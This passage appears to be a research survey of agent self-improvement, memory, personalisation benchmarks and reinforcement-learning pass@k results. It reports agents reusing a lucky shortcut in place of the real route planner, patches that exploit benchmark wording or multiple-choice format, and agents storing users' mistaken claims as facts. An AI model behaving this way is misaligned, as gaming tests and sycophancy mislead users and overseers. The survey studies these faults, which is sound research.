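The map tasks show how an agent can keep reusing a method that first succeeded by luck. The map site sometimes failed to load a route, so the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe, and then guessed the length of the drive. When a task asked whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a local university within an hour, the benchmark marked the agent's answer correct, so the agent saved the trick as a "robust" fallback. In later tasks it retrieved the note and used the estimate instead of the site's route planner. Runs that saved the trick earlier used it more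 often.

Ye and colleagues then gave the note-writer the grading criteria, reports of failed clicks and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Both scores remained below the memoryless agent's 54.8%. The added information helped, but real users rarely supply grading criteria, and much of the loss remains unexplained.

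### Improving the same agent twice

A company may adjust its agent after one set of failures, then again when new kinds of work arrive. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tests whether the gains from such rounds accumulate, using hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks such as recovering a password or repairing insecure code.

In one experiment, three methods first improved an agent on 12 tasks. Then 10 new tasks were added, and the improved agents were tested on all 22 before each method worked on the full set. Each method could make 200 practice attempts per round. The agents all ran on GPT-5.5, and only their scaffolds changed.

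GEPA reviews an agent's attempts and then rewrites the agent's instructions. Meta Harness uses a coding agent to edit the scaffold's code. RELAI-VCL can change instructions, tools or code, and it rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues work at RELAI, the company that developed RELAI-VCL.

Each agent tried every task twice, so its percentage scores correspond to small numbers of successful attempts:

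| Agent | Original tasks after round one (of 24) | New tasks after round one (of 20) | All tasks after round one (of 44) | All tasks after round two (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 15 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 32 | 34 |

The column for new tasks is the total minus the original tasks, and its figure for Wang and colleagues' method matches the 65% they report.

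GEPA improved the agent on the original tasks but made it worse on the new ones. The agent's instructions had grown from 5 lines to 103, organised as lessons about particular tasks. Like an assistant's saved table names, these lessons help mainly when the same work is repeated. Meta Harness made more general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished.

Wang and colleagues conclude that RELAI-VCL transferred best, but their transfer score includes the 12 tasks it had already practised. On the new tasks alone, Meta Harness had one more success than RELAI-VCL. In the second round, however, Meta Harness found no improvement and its score fell by four attempts, while RELAI-VCL's rose by two.

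Only RELAI-VCL improved on new tasks in the first round and on the full set in the second, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by compounding. The second-round improvement was two extra successes. Even if all 44 attempts were independent, one score would have a standard error of about three successes. The tests after the second round also used tasks that the methods had just practised, so the final scores don't show whether the second set of changes would transfer to new tasks. Rejecting changes that break old tasks is sensible, but this experiment is too small to show that it makes gains compound.

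GPT-5.5 proposed the changes in both rounds, so a larger test could show that gains accumulate without showing that the agent had become better at improving itself. Testing for better self-improvement would require the swap test between old and new improvers.

### Controlling which tasks come first

Shuffling tasks shows whether their order matters, but a designer can also choose the order to test a particular kind of learning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues that does this with controlled streams of coding, research and language reasoning tasks. It tests memory and "cross-task composition", which means combining things learned in separate tasks. For example, a database assistant might learn from one question that "vrf" means verified and from another how to remove duplicate rows, and then need both to count verified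 reviews. If it fails, the tester knows that the assistant had the relevant experience and can look for where it lost it.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* applies similar reasoning to agents that do machine-learning research. It measures how earlier projects affect an agent's starting point, the ideas it explores and its final result.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) object that AgentCL and similar benchmarks draw on a fixed pool of problems, each of which appears once or is repeated unchanged. An agent can solve a repeated problem by remembering the answer, and the test can't distinguish that from having learned the method.

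### Returning puzzles and unseen puzzles

Lenton and colleagues built their benchmark, Continual-ARC, from the abstract puzzles in Chollet's ARC-AGI. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. A program can generate new grids for the same rule, so a puzzle can return with the same rule but a different answer.

In the main experiment, an agent works through 200 problems based on 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, in short bursts with long gaps between them. The agent sees a label for the rule and an input grid. It can submit an answer, which the benchmark marks right or wrong, or ask for an example of the rule. The agent loses one point for each wrong answer and each example, with at most eight of each, and loses the full 16 points if it fails the problem.

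Afterwards, the researchers freeze the agent and give it 100 new problems based on the old rules, then 100 puzzles with rules it has never seen. They repeat both tests with a copy whose stored material they wipe before each problem. If U₀ is the share of the points budget that the wiped copy uses and U is the share that the experienced agent uses, the saving is:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

An agent that uses 60% of its budget, compared with 80% for the wiped copy, has a saving of 0.25. Lenton and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, mostly in an agent framework called prime-agent:

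| Model and what it keeps | Saving on returning puzzles | Saving on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, every example it has paid for | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, a tested program for each puzzle | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, changes to its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM, its own notes | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GLM, its own notes, with instructions to save programs | 0.74 | 0.07 |

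Notes helped little even on returning puzzles, unless someone told the agent what to record. GLM's saving was 0.12 in the run shown and averaged 0.25 over three runs, still less than it could have achieved by keeping the examples. Its notes contained a rule for every puzzle, but the framework loaded only six notes at the start of each problem, before the puzzle was known, so the right rule reached the model on 40 of 154 returns.

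The stronger model GPT-6 Luna had similar trouble in three different frameworks, including Hermes, which had benefited from stored experience in PAST-Bench. With explicit instructions to write, test and save a program for each puzzle, its saving on returning puzzles rose to between 0.62 and 0.72. Luna could therefore use memory well, and the frameworks' standard instructions caused much of the trouble.

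None of the note-taking agents had a saving clearly above zero on unseen puzzles. A program that solves one puzzle usually won't solve another. Gains can therefore be limited to tasks the agent has already seen, even when there is no company or user to adapt to.

Notes might still transfer if they contained something more general. The 25 rules came from a pool of 400, all of which combine operations from the same library of 160, such as filling cells and moving shapes. An agent could save code for these operations and reuse it on unseen puzzles. None of the agents did so, and Lenton and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to these particular systems. They cite earlier work in which notes about general concepts raised a language model's score on ARC puzzles.

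### A rise from 18% to 62%

Only changes to the weights clearly helped with unseen puzzles. During training, Qwen worked through the problems while GLM, which had expert instructions, showed what it would have done in the same situations. Qwen then learned to imitate GLM's choices. Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles before training and between 47 and 52 in repeated tests afterwards.

Lorica reports a larger rise, from about 18% to 62%, when two users shared one model. Lenton and colleagues give a saving of 0.40 for two users, compared with 0.29 for one. These figures are consistent if a solved puzzle uses about a fifth of its budget, since a rise from 18% to 50% solved would then mean a saving of about 0.30, and a rise to 62% about 0.41.

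Part of the rise from 18% to 62% came from learning to use the prime-agent framework. Without the framework, in a simple loop that only let it ask for examples and submit answers, untrained Qwen solved 31 of the unseen puzzles, 13 more than it solved with the framework. If training only removed that handicap, it would account for 13 of the 44 points gained. Expert instructions alone brought untrained Qwen to between 22 and 33 successes within the framework, also far short of 62.

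The remaining 31 points suggest that Qwen got better at the puzzles themselves, although the split isn't exact. The trained model could also use the framework's tools, which the simple loop didn't have. The 100 puzzles are public, so some may have been in Qwen's original training data, but the untrained copy had the same advantage.

The two "users" had no preferences or personal facts for the model to learn. Each was a separate stream of problems based on 25 different rules, so a second user mainly gave the model more varied practice. Going from two users to four brought no further benefit; the saving was 0.39.

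Better results on unseen puzzles are a capability gain, but this gain is harder to call self-improvement because a stronger model supplied the correct choices. Lenton and colleagues also tried to train Qwen on its own successes and failures, without the stronger model, but those attempts did not work.

### An agent that edits its own code

Gains that transfer can also come without training. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent rewrote its own scaffold while the model's weights stayed fixed. The system tests each change on programming tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts a change only after proving that it helps.

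The process starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, the software picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The software tests the new version and keeps it as long as it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen. Later versions can then build on changes that didn't help at first. The line leading to the best agent included two drops in score.

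After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench, the collection of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. The search had used the same benchmark to choose among versions, so Zhang and colleagues also tried the best agents in settings that had played no part in the search:

| Test | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, running on o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
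| SWE-bench, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after improving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after improving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Polyglot is a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. An agent that had practised on Polyglot scored 30.7% there, so the agent from SWE-bench got almost the whole benefit without that practice. On SWE-bench, the agent from Polyglot gained only 4.5 points, compared with 30 for an agent that had practised on SWE-bench. If each score covers 200 tasks, as in the tests with other models, 4.5 points could be noise. The difference may arise because SWE-bench often requires changes to several files in a large project, while most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file.

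The changes also worked in other programming languages. Zhang and colleagues ran one search using only Python tasks, then tested the resulting agent on other languages. It did about as well as an agent developed using tasks in all of them, and much better than the original agent.

These gains transferred because the agent had found generally useful ways of working. It learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, replace short pieces of text, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best one. Any programmer using the agent could benefit from these changes.

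The size of the gains partly reflects a weak starting point. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a minimal agent, and the best result on SWE-bench was comparable to that of a human-designed open-source agent. With the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than its predecessor had, which suggests that the scaffold was limiting its performance. Much of its rise to 59.5% may therefore have come from eliciting ability the model already had. The system as a whole still became more capable, and the agent made the changes itself.

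There is some evidence that the agents also became better at making improvements. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every edit, progress slowed early. But the two searches soon had different archives to work from, so the experiment didn't compare editing agents from the same starting point. The agents couldn't change the rules for choosing which version to edit next.

Later systems have changed parts of this process. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants as well as its own score, and Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its tools while working on a problem. Hyperagents goes further by letting the system edit the procedure that produces its changes. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this brought gains across different fields, although Wang and colleagues note that its evaluation still depends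 on benchmarks.

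## Experiments on personalisation and its effect on accuracy

Most of the coding, database and puzzle tasks described so far have the same right answer no matter who asks. Personalisation benchmarks give a system one user's history and a request, then score whether the answer suits that user. A system can do well on them without getting better at anything else, and several studies have found that information about the user makes models less accurate.

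### What the benchmarks ask

Much of this work started with LaMP, released in 2023. It has seven tasks, such as tagging films and writing headlines, and supplies examples of what each user wrote or chose before. In one early task, the model is given older articles from a user's profile and puts a news article into one of 15 categories. *PRIME* (2025), which compares personalisation methods, describes LaMP as mainly a test of surface-level fit, such as imitating someone's writing style.

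*LongMemEval* (2024) tests what a chat assistant remembers from earlier sessions. Its 500 questions require the assistant to find stated facts, combine facts from several sessions, reason about dates, track facts that change, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. For example, if a user mentions running on Tuesdays and two months later moves the run to Thursdays, the assistant should answer "Thursday" when asked which evening to keep free for running.

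*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 users who mostly reveal their preferences indirectly. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to polish an email that mentions a pollen allergy. Much later, the user asks for ideas for a spring weekend, and the model chooses among four replies. All four are reasonable, but only one fits this user, perhaps a walk by the river instead of a picnic in a meadow. Other questions test whether the model refrains from using details such as a phone number the user pasted in, a friend's tastes, or something the user asked it to forget.

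OpenAI's 2025 models answered between 37% and 48% of these questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. They scored 49% when a preference matched a stereotype about the user's background and 33% when it went against one, so they were probably relying partly on demographics. When the preference belonged to someone else, they scored 17.5% because they tended to treat it as the user's own.

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI systems learn from user feedback. A language model plays the user and responds to the system's answers with criticism, a "like" or a click on "copy". The researchers then test the system, which can store this feedback, on new cases from the same 11 datasets, which cover legal, academic and everyday tasks. None of the three dedicated memory systems tested consistently beat a plain search through the old conversations. The simulated user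 often had access to the correct answer or the marking criteria, so its feedback was better informed than most real users' would be.

### What a high score means

A model's score on LongMemEval can vary widely with the information it is given. In *Reglos*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B with its weights frozen, so its underlying reasoning ability stayed the same. It scored 6% without memory, 68% when it read the full history and 84% with their memory system. *Beyond Recall* (2026) adds that every correct answer on LongMemEval is something said in the conversation, so a system at the top of the rankings can do badly on a test of how a particular person reasons.

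PersonaMem-v2 requires more inference, and models can improve at it with training. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, which then scored 53.8%, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. None of the test users appeared in its training data, so this is a capability gain at the stated task of inferring preferences. It doesn't make the small model a better reasoner than GPT-5-Chat in general. Some of the learning also depended on the format, since a version trained only on multiple-choice questions did 13.1% worse when it had to write its own replies.

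Jiang and colleagues argue that reasoning drives success on their benchmark, because OpenAI's reasoning models did best. *PRIME* found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning often did worse than answering directly, while reasoning tailored to the user helped. The two findings are compatible if longer reasoning helps only when it is about the particular user.

A single personalisation score can also hide differences in what each method does well. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compares two methods on the same 50 simulated users. Training a small set of extra weights on each user's history was 47 points better at matching the user's style than searching the history for relevant passages, but searching was 90 points better at declining to answer questions about facts the user had never mentioned.

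### Giving the system another user's history

The most direct way to check whether a gain comes from personalisation is to replace the user's history with someone else's. If the score stays the same, the history may only have provided useful examples of the task. A lower score is harder to interpret, because another user's history usually differs in topic as well as taste.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tried to separate topics from tastes on LaMP's news task. They trained a small system to use six articles from a user's profile, then supplied other histories:

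| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in the same system | 74.5% |
| None, in a system trained without histories | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but most of that drop came from the change in topics, so it is weaker evidence of personalisation than it looks. When the system saw only the six category labels, with no article text, swapping in a random user's labels still lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. The user's own history raised accuracy by only 0.9 points compared with other people's articles on the same topics.

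The measured gain from personalisation also depends on the baseline. The user's own history added 4.8 points over the same system with no history, but only 2.3 points over a system trained to work without one. A system that has learned to rely on a history does worse when it is missing, so removing the history overstates its benefit. This should matter less for agents that keep notes, because their models usually haven't been trained to depend on those particular notes.

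Romanova and colleagues also trained the system on half the users and tested it on all of them. For users in the training data, the system scored 3.2 points higher with their own history than with a similar user's. For new users the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so using their own history may not have helped. These results come from a small model and a task that leaves little room for personal taste, since most readers would probably agree on whether an article is about politics.

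Swapping profiles has a larger effect when the user's preferences determine the right answer. In *PersonaDual*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 to pick the reply a given user would prefer. It chose correctly 52.0% of the time with no profile, 50.2% with an unrelated person's profile and 78.5% with the right one. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which predicts people's decisions from their financial records, also found that the right profile reduced errors in predicting people's confidence in their beliefs, while an unrelated profile did not help as much. Results for trade size were less stable. Neither comparison used a similar user's profile, so the profile of someone with similar interests might produce some of the same gains.

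*Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a stricter test that replaces single records with another user's records on similar content. Human judges also give separate ratings for whether an answer does the task correctly and whether it matches the user's style, so that a closer match in style can't be mistaken for a better answer.

### A memory system rewritten by a coding agent

Reglos, the memory system that Yang and colleagues built, changes in two ways. During use, it adds facts to each user's record, marks old preferences as out of date and notes what the user has asked it to forget. Between releases, a coding agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5.5, reads examples of failures and rewrites the scaffold that all users share. A second agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, rejects patches that exploit the benchmark, for instance by recognising the wording of its answer options. Each remaining patch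 is kept only if it passes a fixed test.

On PersonaMem-v2, Reglos scored 67.7%, against 40.0% for the same model without memory. Yang and colleagues also ran versions in between, some of them with Reglos's written rules for using memory, such as never relying on anything the user asked it to forget:

| System, all using Qwen3.8-27B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.0% |
| No memory, with the rules | 43.1% |
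| Simple search of the user's history | 53.3% |
| Simple search, with the rules | 58.0% |
| Reglos | 67.7% |

A simple search of the user's history provides 13.3 of the 27.7 points gained, which is a fair estimate of how much knowledge of the user helps with an ordinary method. The other 14.4 come from better rules, storage and recall, which are the same for every user. If the rules are added before the history, the split is 14.9 and 12.8. Each part accounts for about half in either order. The two also depend on each other, because the rules add only 3.1 points without a history to apply them to.

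The 40.0% score without the history is high, given that Jiang and colleagues had tried to remove every question a model could answer that way. One likely reason is that the right reply to some questions leaves out personal details, and a model that knows nothing about the user can choose it. Reglos's lead over other memory systems also came mostly from such questions. It scored 88.1% on questions involving private data, while the other systems scored between 42.9% and 47.6%. On four of the five ordinary types of preference, it was within 4 points of the best other system.

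The coding agent was responsible for only part of the improvement. Four accepted changes raised the score on development questions from 54.2% to 60.7%, and the largest gain came from rewriting the rules. A later patch raised the score from 63.4% to 67.7% on 5,000 questions from 200 users the agent had never seen. Because this gain carried over to new users, it came from a better method rather than better profiles of particular users.

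It is less clear whether that method would help outside the benchmark. The later patch barely changed accuracy on users' own preferences (65.6% before, 66.1% after). It mainly helped with requests to forget and with other people's details, partly through a step that checks each of the four candidate replies against those requests and details. On the development questions, the full patch raised accuracy from 64.5% to 69.6%, but without this step accuracy was 63.4%, lower than before the patch. Real users don't supply four replies to choose from. An assistant could draft several and check them itself, but Yang and colleagues did not test that. The second agent may have caught cruder tricks but let through a method that depends on the test being multiple choice.

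Yang and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement, but the coding agent's own model stays fixed. A better memory for users' preferences doesn't make the agent better at writing patches. People also chose the goal, the test questions and the rule for accepting changes.

In *User as Engram* (2026), the model stores facts about each user in a separate table and the skill of reasoning with such facts in a small set of weights shared by all users. On questions that required inference from the facts, this design was on average 5.6 times as accurate as storing facts and skill together in separate weights for each user. It also did not make the model's reasoning worse for any user.

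### Whether user profiles raise or lower accuracy

Many questions have nothing to do with the person asking, but an assistant may load the user's profile anyway. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on medical research questions and trivia, with profiles that were either unrelated to the question or written to fit it:

| Model and questions | No profile | Unrelated profile | Related profile |
|---|---|---|---|
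| DeepSeek-R1, medical research | 45.2% | 34.5% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, medical research | 44.4% | 38.5% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, trivia | 65.4% | 62.4% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, trivia | 58.5% | 56.3% | 58.0% |

Unrelated profiles lowered accuracy in all four cases, and related profiles raised it in one of them. A third model, which was trained for personalisation, gained more. Its accuracy on the medical questions rose from 36.8% to 48.0% with a related profile. But GPT-4o wrote the related profiles after seeing the questions, so they may have served as hints about the subject. A real user's profile would be related to only some of that user's questions.

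The harm is at least partly avoidable. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to decide for each question whether to reason with the profile. It scored 54.0% with unrelated profiles and 57.5% with related ones over five sets of factual and mathematical questions, compared with 54.7% for their no-profile reference result.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found smaller losses on school maths, common sense and general knowledge. Adding a profile with details such as age, job and health lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. The researchers had reworded the questions in a conversational style that might invite personal answers, so the loss on plainly worded questions could be even smaller.

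Profiles had a stronger effect on advice. With no profile, GPT-5.4-mini mentioned 86.5% of the options that would have been useful to the user, but with the profile, only 46.9%. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the responses they tested switched sides. Asking models to first consider whether the profile was relevant removed most of the needless personal references but restored few of the missing options.

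Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, count the errors that personalisation causes. For a question x and user information u:

Hall(x, u) = 1 if the model answers x correctly without u but incorrectly with u, and 0 otherwise

This measure counts harm but not the net effect. If a profile makes 6 out of 100 correct answers wrong and corrects 4 others, the measure counts 6 errors, but accuracy falls by only 2 points. Both numbers are useful, because the people who get the 6 wrong answers gain nothing from the 4 corrections.

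Sun and colleagues also used small language models to simulate students who learned facts by talking to a larger model. The simulated students were on average 10.5% less accurate when the larger model had access to a user's history. People might be better than these small models at noticing a strange answer, so the result at most suggests that human learners could be misled too.

Personalisation can affect a model's reasoning even when no answer is clearly wrong. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models stored details such as a user's age, job or disability, and found that their reasoning on open-ended questions changed while the final answers still looked plausible. These questions have no correct answer, so a change could be an appropriate adjustment or a bias. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer fault,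 in which irrelevant preferences led assistants to misunderstand users' requests.

### How a user's claim becomes a stored fact

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the profile. Agents that write their own notes can also record a user's mistaken opinion and later treat it as established. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* with the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark, where sycophancy means going along with a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. They ran the benchmark's 1,600 tasks on sixteen models in two agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw.

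In one task, a user who runs an organising business insists that people should catalogue everything and never throw anything away, a method the user calls "Sentimental Archiving". The agent goes along with this and records in its user profile that the user prefers the method. The researchers then wipe the conversation and open a new session, where the framework loads the profile as trusted background. The user asks for a guide to help new clients tackle a cluttered room, without mentioning the method. The agent's guide tells the clients to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

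The note would be harmless, and perhaps useful, if the user were asking about their own attic. It causes trouble because the agent treats one person's preference as sound advice for other people.

The claim can also seem more authoritative once the agent writes it down. In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a standard procedure, although the user had been less definite. In 25.0%, the agent's note left out that the claim came from the user. In a later session, the agent can't check the original conversation, so it can't easily tell that "discarding items is harmful" was only an opinion.

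A judging model scored whether later answers sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. Averaged over these four faults, the failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The second figure is high for agents with no record of the claim. The follow-up questions were close to the claim's subject, and one poor answer out of three counted as a failure, so some models probably failed for reasons unrelated to memory.

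The 32.5-point difference may also overstate the effect of saving, because agents may be more likely to save claims they would have accepted anyway. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the difference to 28.4 points, which is still large. The effect also appeared when the later questions came from a different domain, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

Newer models failed much less often overall. In Hermes, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four companies, the failure rate was still 40.8% after a saved claim, compared with 16.8% otherwise.

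Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. In Hermes, when the later questions stayed on the same subject, failures fell from 36.3% to 33.6% if the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% if the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. Telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified reduced failures the most, to 27.8%. This might also make it ignore the user's real preferences, but the researchers did not test for that.

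## Experiments that change a model's weights

Testers can measure what a model has gained from training by comparing it with an earlier copy. Many experiments since 2025 have done this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers and assigns the reward. Scores on new problems usually rise. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the earlier copy could not, or only solves more often the problems that the earlier copy could solve sometimes.

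### Counting attempts

The main measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average over all its problems. Testers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Simply using c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. The standard estimator instead works out how often k attempts drawn from the n would all be wrong:

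pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Using the 25% success rate in the first formula would give 44%.

Suppose a database assistant gets the same 100 questions before and after training:

| | Before training | After training |
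|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on 60 ordinary questions | 30% | 80% |
| Success per attempt on 20 hard questions | 5% | 20% |
| Success per attempt on 20 very hard questions | 0% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 19% | 52% |
| Pass@100 | 80% | 80% |

The assistant is far more reliable after training, but it can't answer any question that it couldn't have answered before with enough attempts. Training could also reduce the range of questions it can answer. If its success rate on ten of the hard questions had fallen to 1 in 10,000, pass@1 would still have risen to 50%, but pass@100 would have dropped to about 70%.

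### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this second pattern in real models. They compared open models before reinforcement learning (the base models) and after it. They tested maths with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B, using six benchmarks that ranged from school to competition problems. Other tests covered programming and problems that include images.

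The trained models led when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
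|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the benefit and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a group of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

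Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. One piece of evidence is that a base model assigned high probability to a trained model's answers, but that test covered only two problems. The comparison with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, is more informative. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outscored its base model at every number of attempts. The trained learner in Continual-ARC, which improved on unseen puzzles, also had a stronger model to imitate.

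### Lucky guesses and noisy curves

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if another model judges the reasoning correct too. It argues that flawed solutions inflate ordinary pass@k and hide what training has achieved.

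Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked the reasoning on the hardest problems by hand. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and to 5 of 6 AIME problems. The samples are small, but the base models also caught up on programming tasks, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing probably explains some of the base models' success on maths, but not the whole pattern.

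A second objection is statistical. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, counts the curves as crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some small k and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correcting for multiple tests. The trained models may still have lost some ability, because a small loss is hard to detect with 1,000 problems.

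The length limit on answers also matters, because a model that reaches it before finishing gets no credit. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one base model ran out on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On the same 1,000 problems, the two curves didn't cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed within the margin of error at 16,000 and clearly crossed at 32,000, so the tightest limit had hidden a real loss.

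Yang then tested four models on 1,060 fresh competition problems with the longer limit. Two models with 1.5 billion weights began to fall behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two with 7 billion showed no clear loss within 128 attempts, though that may have been too few to reveal one. In a separate experiment, Yang trained four versions of a small maths model by reinforcement learning. All four fell behind only at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version fine-tuned on example answers stayed ahead throughout.

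### Longer training and lost solutions

ProRL (2025), which trained a small model with unusually long reinforcement learning, attributed the crossing curves to training runs that stopped too early. But its model was one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's test, so longer training doesn't reliably prevent the loss.

Yang's data also show that the loss is concentrated in a few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Training improved average success on hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Sharpening theory predicts this kind of failure when a model's most likely answer is wrong, although here an outside program checked the answers.

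Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why pass@256 can fall even while a model learns something new in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, which already puts pass@256 for that problem at almost 100%. More practice on the problem can barely raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model loses rare solutions to other problems.

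In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. The newly solved problems are good evidence that a model can learn something even when its pass@256 falls. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that had gone unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks.

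It is weaker evidence of entirely new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems, but only rarely.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats training as a change in how often a model uses each of its existing strategies, which are shared across problems. If one strategy suits most problems and another suits a few hard ones, using the first more often raises pass@1 but lowers success on the hard problems. The paper proves that, once strategies have specialised like this, every update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. The curves cross if the losses reach the hardest problems. The proof doesn't cover training that teaches the model a new strategy.

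### Problems the base model never solves

In GRPO, a common training method, the model learns from the differences between its attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, there are no differences to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most in need of new reasoning therefore provide no learning signal. The usual remedies are to train the model on easier problems first or to reward partial progress.

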